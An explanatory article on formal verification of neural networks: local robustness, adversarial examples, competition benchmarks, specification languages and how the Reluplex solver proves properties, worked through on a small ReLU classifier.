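# Certified local robustness and the limits of neural network verification

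## What it means to verify a trained network

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematical statements about what a trained neural network will output. A typical statement covers infinitely many inputs, for instance that the network gives the label "car" to every image that differs from a certain photograph by less than a certain amount. Engineers want such proofs because they put networks into systems where a wrong output can hurt someone, and because networks with excellent test scores sometimes fail on inputs that look ordinary. In 2017, existing dedicated tools could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. That year Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. Researchers have held an annual verification competition since 2020, and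 Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen competing tools in the latest round.

### The network as a fixed function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score per label; the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Between input and output lie layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Most verified networks use the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

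$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $b$ maps its input $v$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wv + b)$, and the network is a chain of such layers, usually without a ReLU at the end.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Verification starts after training, when the weights no longer change. The network is then a mathematical function, and anyone who has its file can write out the formula.

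Seeing what the formula amounts to is harder. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, compares two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

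The second network has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It does not approximate the maximum for all inputs, although those three values could lead one to guess that it does. At (−3, −2), all three hidden units are zero, so the output is just the final bias, 0.07, while the maximum is −2. The guess fails for every pair of negative numbers because the network's output never drops below 0.07.

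### The three parts of a question

A verification question consists of a network, a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The two sets together make up the specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Many authors call the condition on inputs the precondition and the condition on outputs the postcondition. In the notation of Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, the claim to prove is

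$$\forall x:\quad x \models \phi_{\mathrm{pre}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \models \phi_{\mathrm{post}}$$

or in words: whenever an input meets the precondition, the network's output for it meets the postcondition.

One of the aircraft properties has the precondition that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, while one's own aircraft is fast. Its postcondition requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 (in these networks the lowest score wins). Neither condition mentions hidden units. Albarghouthi (2021) states the general rule in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a property describes a network's inputs and outputs, not how the network computes one from the other. The field's standard specification language follows the same rule. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a query should constrain the mathematical function and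 not the details of a file format, so engineers can also restructure a model without rewriting the query.

A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition, and a single one refutes the claim. Competition files describe the conditions for a counterexample, and a tool must either produce one or show that none exists. If the claim holds, the tool's result is a certificate, which is either a proof of the specification or, with a method called randomized smoothing, a statistical guarantee with a stated error rate. The certified region is the set of inputs that the certificate covers.

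### Adversarial examples

Much of the interest in such certificates goes back to an experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network give it a wrong label of their choice. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, this means finding the shortest vector $r$ such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and every pixel of $x + r$ is still a legal value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser that finds approximate solutions.

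For every network they studied and every image they tried, the approximate search found an altered image that a person can hardly tell from the original and that the network gets wrong. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made from a real one by a small, well-crafted change in order to get a wrong output.

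Images altered to fool one network can also fool others, to varying degrees, so the problem is not a quirk of particular networks. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Images made for one simple linear classifier caused another to err 87% of the time, while between two networks with hidden layers the figure was 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interpreted these findings as a sign that even classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. Verification requires only the weaker conclusion that a high score on test images is little evidence of how a network classifies the images right next to them. Researchers have worked on attacks and defences ever since, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues,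 2025) still calls the problem unresolved.

### Local robustness

To rule out adversarial examples by proof, one first has to say what counts as a small change. Two measures dominate. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i| \qquad\qquad \|x - x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

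The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves it by 1 in both. The single-pixel change is therefore larger than the overall brightening in ℓ∞ distance but smaller in ℓ2 distance.

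A network is locally robust at an input $x$, with radius $\varepsilon$, if it gives the same answer for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $y$ is the answer at $x$ and $f_k$ is the score of label $k$, the condition reads

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is ∞ or 2. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also require $y$ to be the correct label. Without that extra demand, a network can be locally robust and wrong throughout the region. For the ℓ∞ distance the region is a box, in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval; for ℓ2 it is a ball. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) uses the example of a car photograph with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale for every pixel independently.

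Most methods work with an equivalent form of local robustness. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin at an input as the score of $y$ minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is locally robust exactly when the smallest margin in the region is above zero. This turns a question about infinitely many inputs into a question about one number, though that number may be very hard to find.

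### A small classifier

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units, the same two that open a longer worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \qquad\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores $h_1 + h_2$. At the point (0, 0) both hidden units are zero, so class B scores 0 and the answer is A. The network is locally robust at (0, 0) for the ℓ∞ distance with radius 1 if the answer stays A for every input with both coordinates in [−1, 1].

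| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0.5, −0.8) | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | A |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | A |
| (1.5, 0), outside the square | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | B |

The claim holds for radius 1. If both hidden units are positive, their sum is $2x_1$, because $x_2$ cancels. If only one is positive, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. None of these exceeds 2 inside the square, so class B never scores above 2 and class A wins by at least 0.5. With radius 1.5 the claim would be false, and the last row of the table would be a counterexample. The following sections show how different methods prove the claim for radius 1 or fail to prove it.

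### Proof and testing

The first five rows of the table are tests. All of them come out as A, and so would a million more inside the square, but infinitely many inputs would remain unexamined. That gap is harmless for this classifier but often not for larger networks, as the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues show. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and misclassified only 1.64% of test images. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images, it made no errors. With noise three times as strong, it misclassified 5%. Yet crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify every image. A tester who relied on random noise would have declared the network safe at 1.7 times the distortion at which it can fail completely. The bad inputs lie in small pockets that random sampling almost never hits. A deliberate search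 is much better at finding them, but if it finds none, either no counterexample exists or the search was not good enough.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false statement proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is not sound, however sophisticated the search. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so "unknown" is a normal result. It does not mean that the network is unsafe, because the method may have been too coarse to find a proof.

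The competition's scoring rules reflect how much worse a false proof is than no answer. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network on it. A proof is much harder to check from outside, so Troxell and colleagues constructed networks whose robustness they could establish on paper and tested popular verifiers on them. They found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. A verifier can therefore be unsound even when the method it implements is sound.

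The proofs also usually concern the function in exact arithmetic, while computers round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They built networks that exploit such differences to behave one way in exact arithmetic and another way on a particular machine, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. This shows that a theoretically sound verifier need not be sound for the network that actually runs. It is not evidence that ordinary networks deviate as badly, because an attacker has to plant this kind of flaw.

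### Why proofs about written code do not carry over

Albarghouthi traces the practice of proving programs correct to Alan Turing, who in 1949 verified a short routine for computing factorials by proving a small lemma for each instruction and then joining the lemmas together. Programmers still work piece by piece, stating what each function requires and delivers, and what stays true on every pass through a loop. They can do this because someone wrote each piece for a purpose and can say what the purpose was. A ReLU network is in one respect simpler than most programs, because it has no loops and uses only multiplication, addition and comparison with zero. But training sets all the weights together so that the final outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides what each unit is for, so there is no ready-made lemma to prove about it. Katz and colleagues conclude that people cannot reason through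 a large network by hand and that the proofs have to be automatic. Someone must still specify what to prove, and for most networks the overall purpose is as hard to write down as the purpose of the parts. For example, there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat that could play the role the definition of a factorial played in Turing's proof.

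## Why most verified properties are local robustness

Researchers tried to prove other properties of neural networks before local robustness. The earliest work dealt with small networks that compute physical quantities, where the obvious thing to prove is that the output stays within safe limits. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella replaced each unit's smooth activation function with a coarser one that linear constraints can describe, then gave the result to a solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. Kuper, Katz and colleagues report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that until shortly before then, solver-based proofs worked only for toy networks of fewer than ten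 neurons. Researchers then moved on to verifying networks used as controllers in autonomous systems. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, properties that depend on a data set, such as robustness, came later.

### The first robustness checks

The discovery of adversarial examples gave verification researchers a new target. These examples were easy to reproduce in almost any image classifier, and their absence was easy to state as a formula. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) measured robustness at an image by the smallest change that alters the label. Finding that change exactly took too much computation, so they searched only the part of the neighbourhood in which every ReLU stays on the same side of zero as it does for the original image. The network is linear in that region, which makes the search easy. But a smaller change that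 alters the label may exist outside it, so the method estimates robustness without certifying it.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that fixes a region around an image and a family of small manipulations, then searches exhaustively for a manipulated image that the network labels differently. If the search finds none, the network is guaranteed to be safe within that region with respect to those manipulations.

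Both methods start from a single image and a region that somebody must choose. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) tried to derive the regions from the data. They took all inputs with known labels and grouped nearby ones with k-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. They kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one label until every cluster had only one. In their two-dimensional illustration, two clusters that mix stars and circles become five that each contain only one shape. Each final cluster has a centre and a radius, so a verifier can check whether the network gives every input in that region the label shared by the cluster's known members.

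Gopinath and colleagues also introduced targeted robustness, a weaker requirement that rules out one particular wrong label. For example, a car's camera network must never classify a green light as red, but classifying it as yellow may be tolerable. In the handwritten-digit and aircraft networks they tested, some regions were safe against every wrong label and others only against certain ones.

The same paper explains why the property has to be local. One could demand that any two inputs closer than ε get the same label, wherever they lie:

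$$\forall x, x':\quad \|x - x'\| < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x')$$

No useful classifier can keep its label unchanged under every perturbation smaller than ε across the full range of possible images, because this requirement fails at every legitimate boundary between two classes. Any image can be turned into any other in steps shorter than ε, so if no step may change the label, every image must have the same label. Local robustness avoids this contradiction by applying the requirement only around chosen inputs, as long as those inputs are not too close to a boundary.

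### What AI safety researchers hoped for

People who worried about advanced AI had more ambitious plans for verification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) listed verification as one of the main areas of research on robust AI. The paper distinguished verification (whether a system meets its formal requirements) from validity (whether a system that meets them may still behave in unwanted ways). It cited seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code researchers had proved correct against a formal specification, as evidence that large proofs are feasible.

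In *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that good average behaviour is not enough for a powerful system, because a rare failure could do irreversible damage. He discussed verification as one of three ways to rule out such failures, along with interpretability (understanding a network's internal workings) and adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail).

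A year later, DeepMind's *Towards Robust and Verified AI* (2019), by Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues, set the goal of building machine learning systems that reliably meet whatever specification is desired. It acknowledged that most work so far had concerned small changes to images, and that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. It proposed having systems learn specifications from partial human descriptions and feedback.

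Local robustness has the logical form Christiano wanted, since it concerns the worst input in a set and not the average one. But the set is tiny, and the property rules out only a changed label. Proving that no input leads to catastrophic behaviour would require a formal definition of catastrophic behaviour, and none of these proposals contained one.

### A specification without a definition

The same gap exists for much simpler tasks, such as recognising cats. A full specification would have to give the right answer for every possible image, and there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images even at the size of an MNIST digit, with 256 brightness levels per pixel. Machine learning problems normally lack such a definition. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people traditionally use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for computing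 the outputs from the inputs.

Local robustness gets around the missing definition by combining a label, which a person assigned to a particular image by looking at it, with the assumption that changes smaller than ε do not affect what the image shows. The resulting specification is complete and requires the network to give that label to every image that differs from the original by less than ε.

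A data set of 10,000 labelled images yields 10,000 local robustness properties once someone chooses the perturbation radius ε. The same method works for cats, road signs and handwritten digits because it does not depend on what the images show.

Robustness properties are available in far larger numbers than properties written by experts. Engineers who knew the application supplied the ten specifications for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposer of a single benchmark for the 2026 verification competition first ran a verifier on 60,000 robustness statements to build it, one for each of 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers. Nobody had to write these statements by hand, which is very convenient for a field that compares its tools by running them on many problems.

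We can try to prove that an ordinary program never crashes or never reads outside its own memory without knowing what the program is for. Local robustness is a similar minimal requirement for classifiers. Nearly every classifier should meet it, at least at a small radius, but meeting it does not make a classifier good at its job.

Cordeiro and colleagues give a more principled reason for the same choice. A specification should cover the inputs that a network will encounter, which researchers call the data manifold. The manifold is usually a small part of the input space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static, and there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. In most cases, though, the manifold has no precise mathematical definition either, so researchers commonly substitute a collection of small regions around the training inputs. On this view, local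 robustness is a rough approximation to "correct on all realistic inputs". Its accuracy depends on how much of the manifold the regions cover, which the proofs do not establish.

The recipe gives sensible specifications only when the radius ε is small enough that a person would still give every altered image the same label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from every possible image. At that radius, the specification for a cat photograph requires the network to label the grey image a cat, and the specification for a dog photograph requires it to label the same image a dog, so no network can satisfy both. Typical radii for colour photographs in the competition are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255.

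### A count of the competition's properties

We can check whether local robustness still dominates by sorting the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, by what a tool has to prove. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, each a set of related problems called instances. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' own descriptions of 23 benchmarks, which are sorted below.

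| What a tool has to prove | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the same answer throughout a region around a known example | 11 | 2,227 |
| A mixture of robustness and other properties | 2 | 182 |
| The output obeys a rule or an error limit from the application | 5 | 530 |
| A controlled system stays safe or stable | 2 | 92 |
| Artificial problems for testing or comparing tools | 3 | 192 |
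| No published description | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 30 | 3,618 |

Robustness accounts for about 62% of all instances and 69% of those with a description, but slightly less than half of the described benchmarks. Its share of instances is higher largely because one benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 short instances. Without safeNLP, robustness would account for about 54% of described instances. One of the seven undescribed benchmarks, malbeware, uses malware classifiers and is probably a robustness benchmark too. "Most" is therefore accurate when counting instances, but not when counting benchmarks.

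Seven of the eleven robustness benchmarks, with 903 instances, use the plain form, in which an image classifier must keep its label while pixel values vary within limits. The other four stretch the idea:

- In safeNLP, the inputs are sentences that a language model has turned into lists of 30 numbers. The proposers altered each sentence in ways that preserve its meaning, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box.
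- MetaRoom covers the images that a camera would take if it moved or turned very slightly. The movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.
- The distribution-shift benchmark attaches a second network that shears a handwritten digit, and varies the shear instead of the individual pixels.
- The benchmark for YOLO, an object detector, requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object.

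All four still take a known example, draw a region around it and demand an unchanged answer.

The competition benchmarks are slowly becoming more varied. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, all of which returned in some form in 2026, along with five new ones. Only one of the five is a standard local robustness benchmark. Judging by their names, two others adapt the aircraft networks to questions about monotonicity and about pairs of networks. The fourth involves adaptive cruise control, and the fifth involves a network with several kinds of input.

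A competition is an imperfect sample of the field because proposers pick problems that are hard for current tools and often discard the easy ones beforehand. VNN-COMP alone also understates the amount of work on control, because controllers have a separate competition, in which a network repeatedly steers a simulated system and the tools have to bound where the system can go. Its 2026 edition had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, 2026).

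### Properties that must hold everywhere

The clearest departure from local robustness is cersyve, a benchmark about safety certificates for controllers. A certificate here is a function that identifies the states from which a system can stay safe forever. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind the benchmark. A state $x$ lists the relevant quantities, such as positions and speeds. A function $h$ expresses the safety requirement, with $h(x) \le 0$ when the state is currently safe, for example when a robot is not touching an obstacle.

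Being safe now is not enough, since a car can be a metre from a wall and going too fast to stop. Yang and colleagues train a network $V$ to mark a smaller set, the states with $V(x) \le 0$. If $g(x)$ is the state one time step later under the given controller, a valid $V$ has to meet two conditions for every $x$:

$$V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \le 0 \qquad\qquad V(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; V(g(x)) \le 0$$

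The left condition ensures that every marked state is safe. The right one ensures that a system in a marked state will still be in one after the next step. Applying the right condition repeatedly shows that the system never leaves the marked set, so the two conditions guarantee safety at all times, even though each covers at most one step.

The argument fails if a single marked state violates either condition, so the proof has to cover the entire (bounded) state space, not just small regions around examples. Yang and colleagues found three difficulties. As the number of state variables grows, counterexamples become so sparse that it is hard to find and remove them all. Training on the counterexamples shrinks the marked set, sometimes until it is empty. The computation needed for verification also typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verifying a fairly small network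 for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours on an ordinary computer.

Their own procedure first trains $V$ roughly, then removes counterexamples in batches, and finally runs the verifier, and training continues on the counterexamples it finds until none remain. It succeeded on all nine of their control tasks. In the simplest, which has two state variables, the initial network overestimated the safe set, marking some unsafe states as safe, and the later stages corrected this. The competition networks based on these tasks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million.

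Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns stability, meaning that a system settles at a target state. This is usually proved with a Lyapunov function, which, like the height of a ball in a bowl, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. If a tool can show that the function decreases throughout a region, the system cannot circle around or drift away while it stays there. The competition example is a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring-shaped set of states where the Lyapunov function lies between two given values.

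These proofs establish much more about behaviour than a robustness certificate does, but they depend on more assumptions. In both benchmarks, the file the tools analyse contains a model of how the physical system moves. For the quadrotor, that model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so the guarantee applies to a real quadrotor only as far as the model is accurate.

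### Comparing inputs and comparing networks

Other properties involve more than one input and output. A network is monotonic if a larger input never leads to a smaller output. For example, database software can use a network to predict how many records a query will match, and widening the query should not lower the prediction. Checking this requires running the network on two inputs at once. Local robustness needs only one run, because the answer for the original image is already known.

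Until recently, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, could not directly express such comparisons. Version 1.0 supported only one network with one input and one output, so researchers who wanted to compare two runs first had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier cannot reuse results from one copy to speed up its work on the other, and that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy.

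Two older benchmarks needed workarounds for this. One uses a network that plans the operation of a power grid. The physical limits involve sines and cosines, which the language did not support, so the proposers added a part to the network that calculates how badly a plan violates the limits. In the other, the permitted output depends on the input, so the proposers added connections that copy the input to the output, allowing a condition on the output to refer to both. Image robustness needed no such workaround. Its specifications are long, at a couple of thousand lines for one small image according to Cordeiro and colleagues, but a short script can write them. The language thus made it easier to keep working on robustness than to try other properties.

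Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the successor on December 14, 2025. A query can now declare several networks, or several copies of one. For monotonicity of a network $f$ with one output, it declares two copies with inputs $a$ and $b$ and describes a counterexample:

$$a \le b \quad\text{and}\quad f(a) > f(b)$$

If a sound verifier shows that no such pair exists, the network is monotonic. Global robustness can be stated the same way, as the absence of two nearby inputs that get different answers.

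An equivalence query checks whether two networks, given the same input, can produce outputs that are too far apart. Engineers can use it to check that a network's behaviour has barely changed after they retrain it or store its weights with less precision to save memory. The older network serves as the specification for the newer one, so nobody has to define correct behaviour. A proof of equivalence does not show that either network is right, since both may make the same mistakes.

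Version 2.0 also allows conditions on the values inside a network. Roy and colleagues say these could be used to reason about attention, the mechanism many language models use to weigh different parts of a text. Writing such a condition requires knowing what the internal values should be, which is difficult because the parts of a network, unlike those of an ordinary program, are unlabelled.

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new language, and four in the additional track existed only in that version. Those four have 200 instances, about 6% of the total. Researchers can now specify richer properties in the new language, but so far they have proposed few problems that depend on it.

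### Inputs with a physical meaning

Most of the application-specific properties are written for networks whose inputs each mean something on their own. The aircraft networks, for example, have five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. An engineer can therefore say what the network should not advise when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the brightness of the 312th pixel of an image, because a pixel means nothing apart from the others.

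Having few inputs also helps, mainly because a proof over an entire input space quickly becomes impractical to compute as inputs are added. The control certificates have at most six inputs, while a small colour photograph has 3,072. The number of inputs matters less for whether one can state a property at all. For example, the power-grid benchmark has up to 402 inputs, but its rules come directly from the physics of electrical networks.

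Two benchmarks extend this approach to cameras by changing the network's input. In cGAN, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a stated distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The benchmark joins the two into a single network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool must prove that the estimate is close to the stated distance. LinearizeNN does the same for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Its specification limits how far the controller may depart from a simpler model.

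These are statements about what an image shows, which local robustness cannot express. They are possible because the generator ties each image to a known distance or position. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not apply when a real camera produces something else, for example because of rain on the lens or a kind of vehicle the generator never learned.

### Standards

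Official standards also emphasize robustness. The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), belongs to a series titled *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, lists the stability and robustness of a trained model among the things applicants should verify. Applicants also have to show that a system meets the requirements for its particular function.

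A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, illustrates a broader set of properties. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. The robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 of the readings, and the monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5% to 20% in one direction. The benchmark also includes if-then rules, which require the estimated life to fall within an expected range when the readings lie in certain ranges. A script can generate the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test inputs, but the expected ranges in the if-then rules have to come from knowledge of the component.

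## Exact verification with constraint solvers

A verifier treats a specification the same way whether a script generated it or an engineer wrote it. An exact verifier turns the network into a list of equations and adds conditions that only a counterexample would meet. It then runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying the whole list at once. If the solver finds such values, the inputs among them are a counterexample. If it establishes that none exist, the list is unsatisfiable, which proves the specification because there is no counterexample.

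### From a network to a list of constraints

For the small classifier with radius 1, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the sums that enter the two ReLUs. The list is then

$$-1 \le x_1 \le 1 \qquad -1 \le x_2 \le 1$$
$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$
$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$
$$h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$$

The last line, that class B scores at least as high as class A, is the negation of the property. With more than two classes, the negation is that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, and a solver can check the wrong labels one at a time.

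Every line except the two with ReLUs is linear, and standard algorithms solve linear constraints quickly. Each ReLU adds a choice: it is either active, with $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$, or inactive, with $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied together, so it can handle these choices by trying both options. Once it has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain. The earlier proof by hand for the small classifier worked the same way, with only four cases because there were two ReLUs. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. The problem is NP-complete, as the next section explains, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

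General-purpose solvers had this problem in practice too. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight easy queries about two of the aircraft networks. Each query was whether a certain output could reach a certain value, and the answer was always yes. With four hours per query, two of the SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that the three it answered were those where it could avoid splitting into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

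### How Reluplex works

Reluplex is short for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. Reluplex extends it so that the solver can put off deciding whether a ReLU is active or inactive, and often never has to decide.

Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input $z$ and its output $h$. Linear equations connect $z$ to the previous layer and $h$ to the next one. Only the ReLU constraint connects $z$ and $h$ to each other, and Reluplex temporarily allows values that violate it.

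The linear equations go into a table called the tableau, which expresses some variables in terms of the others. For the small classifier, with $s$ for the score of class B, it starts as

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 \qquad s = h_1 + h_2$$

(Katz and colleagues add an auxiliary variable to each equation, which makes no difference here.) All variables start at zero, which satisfies the equations but not the requirement that $s$ be at least 2.5. Reluplex can directly change only the variables on the right side of the equations. To change one on the left, it first rearranges an equation to swap that variable with one on the right, a step called a pivot. The equations hold throughout, but the limits on single variables and the ReLU constraints may be violated temporarily. Reluplex repairs violated limits first, then mismatched ReLU pairs.

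With radius 1.5 the robustness claim is false, and a possible run goes like this:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $h_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_2$ | $s$ | Next problem to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $s$ is below 2.5 |
| Raise $s$, and $h_1$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | $h_1$ does not match $z_1$ |
| Raise $z_1$, and $x_1$ with it | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | $x_1$ is above 1.5 |
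| Lower $x_1$, raising $x_2$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | $h_2$ does not match $z_2$ |
| Raise $h_2$, lowering $h_1$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | $h_1$ does not match $z_1$ |
| Raise $h_1$, and $s$ with it | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | none |

The point (1.5, 1) is a genuine counterexample, because class B scores 3 there and beats class A. The algorithm found it without splitting into cases.

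With radius 1 there is no counterexample, so repairs alone could go on forever, each one breaking something else. Reluplex guarantees that the search ends by counting the repairs to each ReLU pair and splitting the problem at the fifth. In one subproblem that ReLU is active, and in the other it is inactive. The threshold of five was chosen because it worked well in the experiments.

The small classifier does not even need a split, because Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it goes. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, and neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can exceed 2. But a counterexample needs $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ must each be at least 0.5. Both ReLUs are therefore active, which means that $h_1 = z_1$ and $h_2 = z_2$. The score becomes

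$$s = z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$$

which contradicts $s \ge 2.5$. The list is unsatisfiable, and the classifier is locally robust at (0, 0) with radius 1. At radius 1.5, the same reasoning only shows that $h_1$ is at least −0.5, which is no help.

Tightening was just as useful on the aircraft networks. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits settled all the others. Contradictions also help prune the search. If the algorithm has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once without exploring their other halves.

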